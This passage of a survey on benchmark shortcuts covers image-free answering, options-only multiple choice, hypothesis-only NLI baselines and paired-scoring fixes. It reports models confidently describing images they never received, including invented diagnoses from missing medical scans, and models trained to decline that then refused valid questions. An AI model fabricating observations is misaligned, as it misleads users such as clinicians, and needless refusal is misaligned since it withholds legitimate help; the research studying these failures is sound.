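To build the VQA v2 dataset, Goyal and colleagues showed workers a question about a photograph and asked them to look through 24 similar photographs for one with a different answer. *Yin and Yang* (2015) had already paired clip-art scenes this way for yes/no questions. VQA v2 is a cue-matched control because both photographs in a pair come with the same question. A model that reads only the question must therefore get at least one wrong. The matching was incomplete because workers found no suitable second photograph for 22% of the questions.

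The best model of the time fell from 60.4% on the old test to 54.2% on the new one, and a model that read only the questions fell from 48.2% to 41.4%. The gap between them stayed at 12 to 13 points, so the better model had already been using the photographs, though it also got a lot of help from the wording. When both models were trained on the same amount of paired data instead, the gap grew to nearly 15 points.

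### Filters for questions that need no image

Large language models can often answer questions about an image from general knowledge, without seeing the image. *Are We on the Right Way for Evaluating Large Vision-Language Models?* (2024) gives the example of a map with the question "What is the capital of Nebraska?" It reports that Gemini Pro scored 42.9% without images, compared with 22.1% for guessing, on MMMU, a benchmark of college-level questions with charts, diagrams and photographs.

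Some models may also have memorized the answers. Sphinx-X-MoE scored 43.6% on MMMU without the images and 44.8% with them, while the language model it was built on scored 25.7%. The paper suggests that MMMU questions had leaked into the data used to train Sphinx-X-MoE on images. The researchers built a cleaner benchmark, MMStar, by dropping every question that more than two of eight language models had answered correctly without the image and choosing 1,500 of the rest by hand.

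Yue, Zheng and colleagues (2024) filtered MMMU to make *MMMU-Pro*. They had four language models answer each question ten times without the image, and removed the question if at least three of the models were right more than five times. They also raised the number of options from four to as many as ten, and made a second version in which the whole question appears inside a screenshot or photo.

GPT-4o's score on the filtered questions fell from 64.7% with four options to 54.0% with the longer lists. Part of this drop is due to less lucky guessing. If a model knows a share k of the answers and guesses the rest, its score s is

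s = k + (1 − k) × c, so k = (s − c) / (1 − c)

where c is the chance level. With four options, GPT-4o's score corresponds to knowing about 53% of the answers. On the longer lists, guessing earns 12.8%, because not every question has the full ten options, and the same knowledge would earn about 59%. Less lucky guessing therefore explains roughly half of the drop, although Yue and colleagues don't make this calculation. The added options presumably also made the questions harder.

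### Mirages

In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) tested whether these precautions had worked. They first asked models 200 questions about images, such as "What is the license plate number shown?", without supplying the images or saying that they were missing. The leading models of the time, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, described visual details without any sign of doubt more than 60% of the time on average.

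Asadi and colleagues call such an answer a *mirage*. Without an image, Gemini 3 Pro gave a Texas license plate number. Asked to identify the tissue on a missing microscope slide, GPT-5 described kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 described heart muscle. The researchers also asked Gemini 3 Pro for a diagnosis from five kinds of missing medical image, 200 times for each kind. It named diseases much more often than it answered "normal". A failed upload in a clinic could therefore produce a convincing report of a heart attack.

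Asadi and colleagues then gave four models (Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro) the questions from six published benchmarks, with and without the images. Three of the benchmarks cover general subjects (MMMU-Pro, Video-MMMU and Video-MME) and three cover medicine and biology (VQA-RAD, MicroVQA and MedXpertQA-MM). On average, a model's score without the images was 70 to 80% of its score with them.

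The prompts required the models to base their answers on the image and, on multiple-choice tests, to select exactly one option. A model that pointed out the missing image instead of choosing would have received no credit. The blind scores therefore measure how much a model can get right from the text, but not how often it would answer if it were allowed to decline.

Asadi and colleagues tested the benchmarks more strictly by building a cue-only baseline. They trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model that cannot process images, on 100,000 questions and answers from ReXVQA, a large benchmark of chest X-rays. On test questions it had not seen, it scored higher than every leading multimodal model they compared it with and beat the average radiologist by more than ten percentage points.

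The small model had an advantage because it had trained on many questions from the same source, which the radiologists presumably had not seen. The result is therefore a poor guide to who would read a new X-ray better. But it shows that the text of ReXVQA contains enough information for a model to beat radiologists without knowing what the X-rays look like, so a high score on this benchmark is weak evidence of skill with X-rays.

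Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, explain why ordinary training does little to prevent this. Training rewards a model for giving high probability to the right answer. They prove that the best possible model that ignores the images does worse, on the usual measure of training error, by exactly

I(A; V | Q) = H(A | Q) − H(A | Q, V)

A is the answer, V the image and Q the question. H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty, so the formula gives how much uncertainty the image removes once the model has read the question. If the question leaves two equally likely answers and the image shows which is correct, the difference is 1 bit. If the question already makes one answer 99% likely, the difference is at most 0.08 bits, and the model gains almost nothing by learning to use the image.

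Ordinary training data also contain no missing or mismatched images, so they don't teach a model to reject them. Ahmed and colleagues added such examples, with refusal as the correct answer. This cut the rate of mirages on blank and wrong images from 45–88% to 3–18%, depending on the model. However, some models also refused to answer when the image was correct. In four training runs of the same model, this happened on 3.5% to 25% of questions.

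### Asking for a guess

Asadi and colleagues also found that the wording of the prompt in a zero-signal run affects the result. They tested GPT-5.1 without images in two conditions. One used the usual prompt, and the other added that the image had been removed and asked the model to take its best guess and give a reason. GPT-5.1 scored lower on all three benchmarks when asked to guess. On MMMU-Pro, it did worse in 23 of 30 subjects, better in five and equally well in two.

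Benchmark designers have often looked for questions that don't need the image by asking models to guess. If other models behave like GPT-5.1, this method has missed some of them. Asadi and colleagues suggest that when the model answers as if the image were present, it uses hidden patterns in the questions that it doesn't use when asked to guess. This is possible, but the added sentences changed several things at once, and the researchers didn't test the changes separately. The request for a written reason could have affected the score by itself.

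Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage Probes*, looked for signs of mirages inside two open models. They removed the image and labeled the model's original answer mirage-like if it still gave nearly the same response, and not mirage-like if it said it needed to see the image. They then trained simple classifiers to predict the label from the model's internal activity with the image present. On single answers about radiology images, the classifiers were right 72% to 75% of the time. On two other benchmarks, they were right 57% to 68% of the time.

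Ben-Levi and colleagues propose two kinds of mirage, based on differences between the benchmarks. In one, the model answers directly from patterns in the text, and in the other, it forms something like a false image internally. They leave causal tests of this idea to later work. Their label is also indirect, because a model that examines an image and confirms what the text already suggested will give the same answer with and without the image.

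### What the 70 to 80% means

The Decoder's *AI models confidently describe images they never saw* reported that the images contributed only "the remaining 20 to 30 percent of overall performance". The ratio of a model's score without images to its normal score doesn't support this, because it includes lucky guesses. On a yes/no test such as the version of VQA-RAD that Asadi and colleagues used, random guessing would score about 50%, which is two-thirds of a normal score of 75%.

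The formula for guessing can correct for lucky guesses. GPT-5.1 scored 47.9% on MMMU-Pro without images (829 of 1,730 questions) and 76.0% with them, a ratio of 63%. Asadi and colleagues describe these questions as having four options, so random guessing would score about 25%. Subtracting 25 points from both scores leaves 22.9 and 51.0, a ratio of 45%.

Asadi and colleagues give blind counts for three models on three of the benchmarks. The table applies the same correction to all nine counts, with a chance level of 25% for MMMU-Pro and 20% for the two tests with five options. Asadi and colleagues don't report the corrected figures, which are calculated from their published counts.

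| Benchmark and model | Without images | With images | Simple ratio | Ratio corrected for chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU-Pro, GPT-5.1 | 47.9% | 76.0% | 63% | 45% |
| MMMU-Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49.6% | 68.0% | 73% | 57% |
| MMMU-Pro, Gemini 3 Pro | 44.6% | 81.0% | 55% | 35% |
| MedXpertQA-MM, GPT-5.1 | 43.9% | 65.5% | 67% | 52% |
| MedXpertQA-MM, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49.2% | 65.9% | 75% | 64% |
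| MedXpertQA-MM, Gemini 3 Pro | 37.9% | 77.8% | 49% | 31% |
| MicroVQA, GPT-5.1 | 43.8% | 61.5% | 71% | 57% |
| MicroVQA, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44.9% | 63.5% | 71% | 57% |
| MicroVQA, Gemini 3 Pro | 32.1% | 68.8% | 47% | 25% |

The corrected ratios average 47%, well below 70 to 80%. That is still a serious problem for tests of image understanding, particularly for MMMU-Pro, whose designers had tried to remove questions that models could answer without the image.

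The counts also conflict with the paper's claim that every model scored more points without the images than it gained from adding them. Gemini 3 Pro gained 37 points from the images on MicroVQA and 40 on MedXpertQA-MM, both more than it scored without them. The counts may come from a different run than the headline figures.

The chance level for MMMU-Pro is also uncertain. The official score averages scores on the version with longer option lists and the screenshot version, where random guessing would get about 12.6%. GPT-5.1's corrected ratio would be 56% if both of its scores came from questions with that chance level, and 42% if only the score with images did.

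Even a corrected ratio doesn't measure how often a model ignored the image. A model may be able to answer a question from the text and still use the image when it has one, just as a doctor may suspect pneumonia from a referral letter and then check the X-ray.

### The B-Clean filter

Asadi and colleagues propose a method called B-Clean for repairing existing benchmarks. Every model in a comparison first takes the test without images. The researchers then remove each question that at least one model got right, and compare the models, with images, on the remaining questions. When they applied B-Clean to GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, it removed 77% of the questions in MicroVQA, 74% in MedXpertQA-MM and 75% in MMMU-Pro.

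Many of those questions would have been removed even if the text had given no clue to the answer. If three models guess independently on a question with five options, the chance that at least one is right is 1 − 0.8³, or 49%. With four options, it is 58%.

Ahmed and colleagues applied the same rule to five models and ten sets of questions, and compared the results with random guessing. The rule flagged 61% of the multiple-choice questions, compared with the 70% it would have flagged if all five models had guessed. For yes/no questions, the figures were 86% and 97%. The rule flagged fewer questions than it would have with guessing partly because the models sometimes declined to answer or returned nothing. Ahmed and colleagues conclude that little can be learned from these counts. The rule also flagged 17.5% of the other open-ended questions, which is more informative because a model is unlikely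 to guess a free-form answer correctly.

If some questions could be answered from their text and others could not, the three models in Asadi and colleagues' experiment should have succeeded on many of the same ones without images. On MMMU-Pro, their successes did overlap somewhat. The filter removed 75% of the questions, but would have removed 85% if the models had succeeded independently at the same blind rates. On MicroVQA, it removed 77%, almost the same as the 79% expected from independent successes. The text of MicroVQA clearly helped the models, since they scored well above 20% without images, but it may have done so by making many answers somewhat more likely. In that case, there is no small set of bad questions for a filter to find.

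The filter also distorts the scores on the questions it keeps. GPT-5.1 scored 61.5% on the full MicroVQA test with images, but only 15.4% on the cleaned version, below the 20% expected from guessing. Only 240 questions remained, so the margin of error is about five points either way, and a model that guessed on all of them would score this low about 4% of the time. The low score could be due to chance, but it could also be due to how the questions were selected.

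A model that ignores the images and always gives the same answer to the same question would score zero on the cleaned test, because the filter has removed every question that it answers correctly. A real model may use the image but still lean towards the answer that the text suggests, which is always wrong on the questions that remain. Questions whose official answer is mistaken are also likely to remain, because a model can match that answer only by making an error. A low score on the cleaned test therefore doesn't show how well a model understands images in general.

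Asadi and colleagues accept that the cleaned scores can only be used to compare the models used in the filtering. They point out that the ranking changed on two of the three benchmarks. Both changes were small and could easily be due to chance. On MMMU-Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro overtook GPT-5.1 by 1.1 points, or about five questions out of 428. On MedXpertQA-MM, GPT-5.1 overtook Gemini 2.5 Pro by 2 points, or about ten questions out of 514.

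Repeating the blind test would remove much of the luck. The older filter for MMMU-Pro removed a question only if at least three of four models answered it correctly in most of ten attempts. If the models guessed at random each time, the filter would almost never remove a question by accident. Even if each model picked one arbitrary answer and repeated it, the filter would wrongly remove only about 5% of four-option questions. But because it requires so much agreement, it also leaves in many questions that newer models can answer from the text.

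### Training on the test set

Testing a model without the images shows only which questions it can already answer without them. In *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025) asked what a model could learn to answer from patterns in the benchmark itself. They advise designers to check for this before publishing a test.

The researchers split the test questions at random into five parts. They train a language model that never receives the images on the questions and answers in four parts, then test it on the fifth. After five rounds, the model has answered every question without having trained on that question. The researchers compare its score with its score before training. A large gain means the test contains patterns a model could exploit.

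This training raised the language model's score from 24.7% to 42.7% on VSI-Bench, which uses templates to ask about the number, size and position of objects in videos of indoor scenes. Over half of its counting questions have the answer "2", and some objects, such as dishwashers, vary so little in size that a model can learn their usual dimensions. In CV-Bench, another benchmark built from templates, a book was the closer object in 60 of the 64 depth questions that mentioned one.

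On MMMU, the same training made almost no difference, although GPT-4o could answer 52.3% of the multiple-choice questions without images. Brown and colleagues infer that GPT-4o was mostly using knowledge from its original training, which rebalancing the answers would not remove. By contrast, the language model began at about 25% on both MMStar and the multiple-choice part of VSI-Bench, so the two would have looked equally sound in a simple blind test. After training, its score rose by 5 points on MMStar and nearly 14 on VSI-Bench.

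A model can learn these patterns without training on the test questions themselves. When Brown and colleagues trained a video model on 10,000 questions made with the VSI-Bench templates, its score rose by 20.4 points with the videos and by 18.8 points without them. Someone who saw only the 20.4-point gain might conclude that the model had become much better at spatial reasoning.

The researchers then removed 54% of the VSI-Bench questions, using rules based on the answers, such as whether an object was close to the average size for its type. The trained model's blind score fell from 44.7% to 32.0%, and its score with videos fell from 57.1% to 48.7%. The gap between the two grew from 12.4 points to 16.7. When they removed the same share of questions at random, the gap stayed at 12.4.

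This is a better repair than B-Clean in two respects. The rules don't depend on which questions the tested model got right, so they don't disproportionately remove its lucky guesses. The comparison with random removal also shows that the choice of questions mattered. But the gap widened substantially for only two of the seven models, and the pruning changed the mix of questions, removing 86% of one type and 2% of another. An automatic version of the method widened the gap less, to between 14.1 and 14.7 points.

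### What the images add

These results don't show that models cannot see, and Asadi and colleagues say they don't claim this. On some benchmarks, scores fall sharply when the images are removed. In *Seeing Is Not Reasoning*, Fu, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested eight open models on nine benchmarks. The table gives the average scores on five of the benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Task | With images | Without images |
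|---|---|---|---|
| RefCOCO | Describe a marked region of a photo | 73.5% | 1.6% |
| CountBench | Count objects in a photo | 78.6% | 9.5% |
| InfoVQA | Answer questions about an infographic | 66.0% | 16.9% |
| CLEVR | Reason about simple 3D shapes | 88.8% | 38.2% |
| MMMU | Answer college-level questions | 46.5% | 42.7% |

A model has to extract a lot of information from the photograph to describe a marked region correctly 73.5% of the time. The same eight models gained less than 4 points from the images on MMMU, so that small gain has more to do with MMMU than with the models' ability to interpret images. Three of the eight scored higher without the images.

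Stronger models gain more from seeing the images. The testing company Vals AI reports that the leading models now score slightly above 88.6% on MMMU, the score of the best human experts. No model in these studies came close to that score without the images. Vals AI has since archived the benchmark.

Ahmed and colleagues tested newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which later versions have since replaced. Five models averaged 89% on questions about scanned documents with the images and 12% without them. On MicroVQA, they averaged 60% with the images and 57% without. In Asadi and colleagues' study, the images raised Gemini 3 Pro's MicroVQA score by 37 points. A short response limit cut off some of the five models' answers, which may explain part of the difference. How much a benchmark score depends on the images evidently varies with the model and the way researchers run the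 test.

Researchers must choose what to put in the image's place. Fu and colleagues averaged results from three conditions: no image, a white image and random noise. In *Multi-Modal Data Spectrum*, Madaan, Muhunthan and colleagues (2026) argue that blank images are so unlike normal input that models may react to them unpredictably. They used an image from another question instead. But a model may notice that the new image is unrelated to the question, such as a picture of a brain paired with a question about the layers of the Earth. Ahmed and colleagues found that wrong images of the right type were the hardest for models to detect. Across four versions of one model, some with special training, 46% of answers to such images were mirages, compared with 32% for unrelated images and 18.5% for black ones.

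Madaan and colleagues also did the reverse, keeping the image and swapping the question. Their models could often still pick the right option, presumably because only one of the choices fitted the picture. They tested 23 benchmarks both ways and found only four on which models needed the image and the question together. Several of the others had been designed to stop models from answering from the text alone, but made it possible to answer from the image alone.

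## Text questions answered from the wording of the options

Researchers can also do a zero-signal run on a text benchmark if each item has more than one part. They hide the question, or one of two sentences the model is supposed to compare, and see how well the model does with the rest.

### Half of a pair of sentences

In natural-language inference, a model takes two sentences, a *premise* and a *hypothesis*, and classifies the premise as making the hypothesis true (entailment), making it false (contradiction) or leaving it open (neutral). Crowd workers wrote the hypotheses for SNLI, a dataset with over half a million such pairs. They were shown captions of photographs and wrote one hypothesis of each kind for each caption. One caption described a woman selling bamboo sticks and talking to two men on a loading dock. The hypotheses were that at least three people were on the dock (entailment),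 that the woman was selling the sticks to help provide for her family (neutral), and that she was not taking money for any of them (contradiction).

In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a simple text classifier on the hypotheses alone. It labelled 67% of SNLI's test items correctly, compared with 34% for always choosing the most common label. On MultiNLI, a later dataset with more varied sources, it scored 52% to 54% against a baseline of 35%.

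The crowd workers had also taken shortcuts. An easy way to contradict a caption was to deny it or say that everyone in it was asleep, so words such as "nobody", "no" and "sleeping" were strong signs of contradiction. For entailment, workers made the caption vaguer, turning a dog into an "animal" and a beach into "outdoors". For neutral sentences, they added a reason or a detail, which brought in words such as "because" and "tall" and made the sentences longer. SNLI's instructions may have encouraged this, since their sample entailment for a caption about two dogs running through a field was "There are animals outdoors."

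In *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (2018), Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues tried the same thing on ten datasets and beat the most-common-label baseline on six. They reached 69% on SNLI, where all 52 of the hypotheses they counted with the word "Nobody" were contradictions. On another dataset, some of the classifier's success came from general knowledge, such as correctly guessing that experts were "sentient" in an event and that a campaign was not. Such guesses show some understanding of language, but they don't involve any inference from the premise.

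The problem remains when language models write the pairs instead of crowd workers. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) reports that classifiers given only the hypothesis also score well on these pairs.

### Whether models use the cue

A model that sees both the premise and the hypothesis can still rely on the wording of the hypothesis. To test whether models did this, Gururangan and colleagues split the test items into "easy" ones, which their classifier had got right from the hypothesis alone, and "hard" ones, which it had got wrong. The best of three leading models scored 93% on SNLI's easy items and 73% on the hard ones. The researchers concluded that the models relied heavily on the telltale wording.

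But the hard items are those whose wording points to the wrong label. A model that used only the classifier's cues would score close to zero on them, so a model that scored 73% must have used the premise much of the time.

In *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, Srikanth and Rudinger (2022) tested this more directly with RoBERTa, a language model that scored 70% on SNLI without the premise and 91% with it. They chose items that simpler models had answered correctly and rewrote the premise, but not the hypothesis, so that the correct label changed. One hypothesis was that a little girl was riding her ox in a desert. In the original premise, she was walking an ox in a green field. In the new one, the ox was carrying her through the Sahara, so the label changed from contradiction to entailment.

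A model that used only the hypothesis would have repeated its old answer and got nearly all of these items wrong. RoBERTa scored between 76% and 90% on five of the six kinds of label change in SNLI, and 42% on the sixth, the change from neutral to entailment. Srikanth and Rudinger call high scores without the premise "agnostic warning signs", which suggest, but don't prove, that a model is not using the premise.

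Their result came from one model and two datasets. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) covers more tasks and finds that models with the full input may still rely on such cues, depending on the task and the data. Another way to check for this reliance is to change only the cue. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) does this with AI judges that look for the error in a record of another system's work. It moves one cue and keeps the error where it was, so any change in the judge's answer must come from the cue.

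A low score without the premise can also be misleading. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019) showed this in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* with a deliberately flawed version of SNLI. They copied each item three times, gave each copy a different label, and replaced its premise with the name of that label. A model given only the hypothesis can do no better than chance, because the same hypothesis appears with all three labels, but a model also given the premise can copy the answer from it.

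Someone who tested the premise alone would notice this, so they also used code words to split the answer between the two sentences. When the premise contained code word A, the code words B, F and D in the hypothesis meant entailment, contradiction and neutral, respectively. With a different code word in the premise, B, F and D had different meanings. A reader therefore needs both sentences to work out the label from the code words.

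Feng and colleagues found a milder version of this in the real SNLI. When they gave a hypothesis-only model the last noun of the premise as well, its accuracy rose from 70.1% to 74.6%, equivalent to solving 15% of the items it had previously got wrong. In one case, the noun "camera" led the model to label "The young boy is crying" a contradiction, apparently because children in photographs who face the camera are usually smiling. Some of these gains are legitimate. If the last noun is "train", the premise may well be about a toy train, which is some evidence that a boy is playing with toys.

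### An argument test with mirrored items

In *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments*, Niven and Kao (2019) built a cue-matched control for a test of reasoning. Each item gives a claim, a reason for it, and two possible assumptions, and the model has to choose the assumption that makes the reason support the claim. BERT, a leading language model at the time, scored 77% on the original test in its best run, three points below the average for people without training in the task.

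Niven and Kao doubted that BERT knew enough about the world to do this. They found that "not" appeared in just one of the two assumptions in 64% of items, and that the assumption with "not" was correct in 61% of those. Someone who chose the assumption with "not" in those items and guessed on the rest would score about 57%. On the test items, this rule was right only 52% of the time, so BERT must also have been using other cues. When they trained BERT on the assumptions without the claims or reasons, it still reached 71% in its best run.

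They then gave every item a mirrored twin. This is one of their examples, slightly reworded:

| | Original item | Mirrored twin |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | Google isn't a harmful monopoly | Google is a harmful monopoly |
| Reason | Using Google is optional | Using Google is optional |
| Right answer | Rival search engines do not send users to Google | Rival search engines all send users to Google |
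| Wrong answer | Rival search engines all send users to Google | Rival search engines do not send users to Google |

A model that picks the option with "not" gets the original right and the twin wrong. Any rule based only on the two assumptions, however subtle, also gets only one of the two items right, because it picks the same sentence both times. To get both right, a model has to use the claim.

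BERT averaged 50% on the mirrored test and never scored above 53%. Niven and Kao concluded that it had "learned nothing about argument comprehension". That fairly describes what BERT learned from about 1,200 training items in which the cues worked, but it might have learned more from better data. When they trained it on mirrored items, it scored above chance, which they attribute to cues in the combination of claim and assumption, the kind of pattern Feng and colleagues warned about.

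### Choosing an answer without the question

Large language models can find such cues without special training. In *Artifacts or Abduction*, Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024) gave four models the answer options from three multiple-choice benchmarks without the questions. In 11 of the 12 pairings of model and benchmark, the model scored significantly higher than always choosing the most common answer letter would have. The largest gain was 33 percentage points, on HellaSwag, a common-sense test whose right answers were written by people and whose wrong answers were written by a model.

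To check for memorized answers, Balepur and colleagues gave models the question with all four options identical or blank. Only a model that remembered the correct letter could do well, and the scores were close to the baseline. They also had the models judge each option separately. On two of the three benchmarks, the models scored lower this way than when they saw the options together, so they were probably comparing them.

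Some ways of choosing an answer by comparing the options are more worrying than others. *BenchMarker* (2026) gives the example of a question whose options are Styrofoam plates, motor oil, medicine and a soda can. A model might choose the can because it is the only drink, or because it has worked out that the question is about recycling, which is much closer to answering properly. Balepur and colleagues asked one model to write the missing question before answering. In 43 cases, it chose the right option and wrote a question that one of the options could answer. Of those questions, 42% had the same meaning as the original.

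More reasoning does not seem to help models much when they answer from the options alone. In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (2025), GPT-5 Mini's score without the question rose only slightly when it reasoned for longer.

Training a model to pick the right option without the question helps much more. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) did this with a small language model, Qwen3-4B, in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*. The last column of the table corrects for lucky guesses with the formula used earlier for image benchmarks.

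| Benchmark | Chance level | Score from options alone | Corrected for guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GoldenSwag | 25% | 93% | 91% |
| TruthfulQA, two-option version | 50% | 83% | 66% |
| MMLU-Pro | 10% | 41% | 34% |
| SuperGPQA | 10% | 34% | 27% |
| MMLU | 25% | 39% | 19% |

MMLU consists largely of questions from human exams. MMLU-Pro increases the number of options from four to ten to make the test harder, but GPT-4 Turbo wrote the added wrong answers, and the trained model found the correct answer more often than on MMLU. GoldenSwag is a cleaned subset of HellaSwag, and models prompted without the question do worse on it than on HellaSwag. The trained model still scored higher on GoldenSwag than the 87% it scored on HellaSwag.

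An ordinary model may use much less of this information. Without the training, Qwen3-4B scored only 23% on MMLU-Pro from the options alone.

Stronger models can extract more information from the wording of the options. Ovcharov (2026), in *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, used 11,990 questions from an exam for Ukrainian judges. Claude Haiku 4.5 answered 38% correctly without seeing the questions, compared with 25% expected from guessing. Ovcharov then showed Haiku each set of options eight times in random order and removed the item if it answered correctly at least five times. On the remaining 8,128 items, still without the questions, Haiku scored 20%, but GPT-5.6, which was not used in the filtering, scored 51.5%.

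It is debatable whether GPT-5.6 was cheating. One question is about what a child under 14 may do independently. The right answer is "Perform minor everyday transactions", and one wrong answer replaces "minor" with "various", which looks similar in Ukrainian. A model that has learned the civil code can recognize the real phrase, and knowledge of the law is part of what the exam is meant to measure. But recognizing the phrase does not show that the model can apply the law to a question.

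The problem disappears when the options have no content of their own. On LEXam, another legal benchmark, options such as "i and iii" refer to statements in the question. Models that saw only these options scored at chance.

None of this proves that shortcuts decide which models lead the rankings. In *Is Your Large Language Model Knowledgeable or a Choices-Only Cheater?*, Balepur and Rudinger (2024) tested 12 models on 820 common-sense questions designed to expose models that rely too much on the options. Given both the questions and the options, the models showed no sign of this over-reliance. Those models were much weaker than today's, so the result may not hold for a model that can answer half of a law exam without seeing the questions.

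### The two versions of TruthfulQA

*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) contains 817 questions that some people answer falsely because of a common misconception. The best model tested was truthful on 58% of them, compared with 94% for people. The benchmark was meant for free-form answers, but a multiple-choice version became popular.

Alex Turner and Mark Kurzeja showed how to do well on that version without the questions. Turner, who posts online as TurnTrout, published their analysis in January 2025 as *Gaming TruthfulQA*. It relies on two rules:

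- If one option implies another, it can't be the only right answer. When asked what the song "Puff the Magic Dragon" is about, a model can rule out both "smoking weed" and "smoking marijuana", because if either were right, the other would be too.
- The option least like the others is usually right, because the false options tend to be versions of the same myth. By Turner and Kurzeja's count, this rule alone would score 73% on a sample of 256 questions, where guessing earns 22%.

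Together, the rules would score 79.6% in theory, although Turner says this is probably a slight overestimate because of a labelling error. When Turner had Gemini 1.5 Pro apply them with the questions hidden, it scored 66.6%. GPT-4 scored 60% on the benchmark when the model was released.

Evans, Chua and Lin (2025) responded with *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA*, which gives each question one true and one false answer. They argued that past results were probably sound. If models had used the extra options to narrow down the answer, capable models should have done better on the old version, but nearly all did better on the new one.

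Guessing is also easier with two options, which weakens this argument. A model that knew 60% of the answers and guessed the rest would score about 69% on the old version and 80% on the new one. Even if the two rules had added several points to its old score, it could still have done better on the new version. The comparison therefore makes it unlikely that models relied heavily on the rules, but they could still have used them a little.

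The new version has its own cues. In *Judging by the Cover*, Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier on six surface features of each answer, such as its length, use of negation and amount of hedging. Without access to the questions, it correctly labelled 68.9% of the answers as true or false. According to the paper's project page, 25% of the true answers open with a negation, compared with 6% of the false ones.

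This pattern is hard to avoid in a test about myths, since the truthful reply to a question about a myth is often "No". Namjoo and colleagues removed the pairs of answers that contributed most to the pattern, keeping 476 of 790. The classifier's accuracy fell to 52%, but the ranking of 14 open models stayed much the same, with a correlation of 0.915. The surface features therefore probably had little effect on how those models ranked. However, the filter targets only six features, while the model Chandak and colleagues trained could use any pattern in the wording.

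Length is a far stronger cue in HaluEval, a benchmark for spotting made-up answers. Namjoo and colleagues found that the made-up answers in its question-answering part average 11.2 words and the accurate ones 2.3. Turner and Kurzeja calculated that labeling every answer longer than 27 characters as made up would be right 93% of the time, while GPT-3.5 was right 63%.

### Grading free-form answers

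Chandak and colleagues recommend removing the options. In their method, *answer matching*, a model receives only the question and writes its own answer. A second model then checks whether this answer means the same thing as the official one. The second model doesn't need to be able to solve the problem.

They compared several ways of grading a model's answers to difficult mathematics problems, which software can check. They used Scott's π to measure how well each method agreed with the software, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Multiple-choice grading scored only 0.26. A large model that graded free-form answers without the official solution scored 0.72, and a very small model that had the solution scored 0.97. On two science and general knowledge benchmarks, recent models that graded with the reference answer agreed with human graders about as well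 as the human graders agreed with each other.

Removing the options also affected scores and rankings. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, models' scores fell by more than 20% without the options. Shortcuts can't account for all of this drop, because options also allow lucky guesses and may reveal a calculation error when a model's result isn't among them.

Answer matching cost no more than multiple choice across 17 models, because the models wrote longer responses when given options. A bigger drawback is that many questions make no sense without their options or have several good answers, so Chandak and colleagues had to drop more than half. The remaining questions were more often about science and mathematics, so the cleaned test covered a narrower range of knowledge. Chandak and colleagues also didn't test whether a model could get credit from the matcher by giving a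 vague answer or several answers at once.

### When the cautious answer is always right

A model can also do well without relying on the wording if the same kind of answer is right on every item. In February 2026, a question spread on social media: if the car wash is 50 metres away, should I walk or drive? Most chatbots said to walk, even though the car has to be at the car wash. Researchers have since built benchmarks of similar questions, each with a hidden constraint that rules out the obvious choice.

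Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, point out that a model can pass such a test by always choosing the more cautious action, the one that would satisfy the constraint if there were one. They wrote 100 pairs of questions in which a small change removes the constraint. In one pair, the only change is from a couch, which is too heavy to carry, to a lamp. The paired score is

½ × [p_A + (1 − p_R)]

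where p_A is how often the model chooses the cautious action when the constraint applies, and p_R is how often it does so when the constraint is gone. A model that is always cautious scores 100% on the usual kind of test and 50% on this one.

| | Cautious with the constraint (p_A) | Cautious without it (p_R) | Paired score |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99% | 12% | 93.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 18% | 90.8% |
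| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 31% | 80.5% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80% | 39% | 70.5% |
| Human raters | 96% | 10% | 93.3% |

For all ten models, the usual score was 4 to 11 points higher than the paired score. Claude Opus 4.6 fell from first place to fourth under paired scoring. The human figures are somewhat inflated because Li and colleagues kept only the questions on which the same raters had largely agreed.

The questions without a constraint reveal response bias, as single touches do in the two-point test.

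A model can give the right answer because of a general preference. GPT-OSS-120B was the only one of seven open models to recommend driving to the car wash in all six wordings of the question. Li and colleagues measured how strongly each model preferred walking at different distances, both for the car wash and for a trip to a coffee shop. GPT-OSS-120B preferred walking only weakly, even when the coffee shop was 10 metres away. The need to bring the car shifted its answer modestly, as it did for the other models, but this was enough to make it recommend driving.

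The same bias can make a bad fix look harmless. Li and colleagues told DeepSeek R1 to imagine that the most important object or place in the question was missing. Its score on questions with a constraint hardly changed, but on questions without one it chose the cautious action 31 percentage points more often.

Graders can make the same error. Li and colleagues had GPT-5.4 mark 480 answers that the researchers had already scored by checking which option was chosen. When GPT-5.4 was given only the question, the correct answer and the response, it matched their scores every time. When its instructions also described the hidden constraint, it marked as wrong 95 of the 96 correct answers to questions that had no such constraint.

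## Abstract puzzles solved by a rule nobody intended

Each puzzle in the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) shows a few pairs of coloured grids, where the second grid in each pair is a changed version of the first. A model has to work out a rule from these examples and apply it to a new grid, getting every cell right. The AI researcher François Chollet introduced ARC in 2019. He built the puzzles on ideas he took to be close to innate in people, such as objects, numbers and simple geometry, and argued that ARC could measure "a humanlike form of general fluid intelligence".

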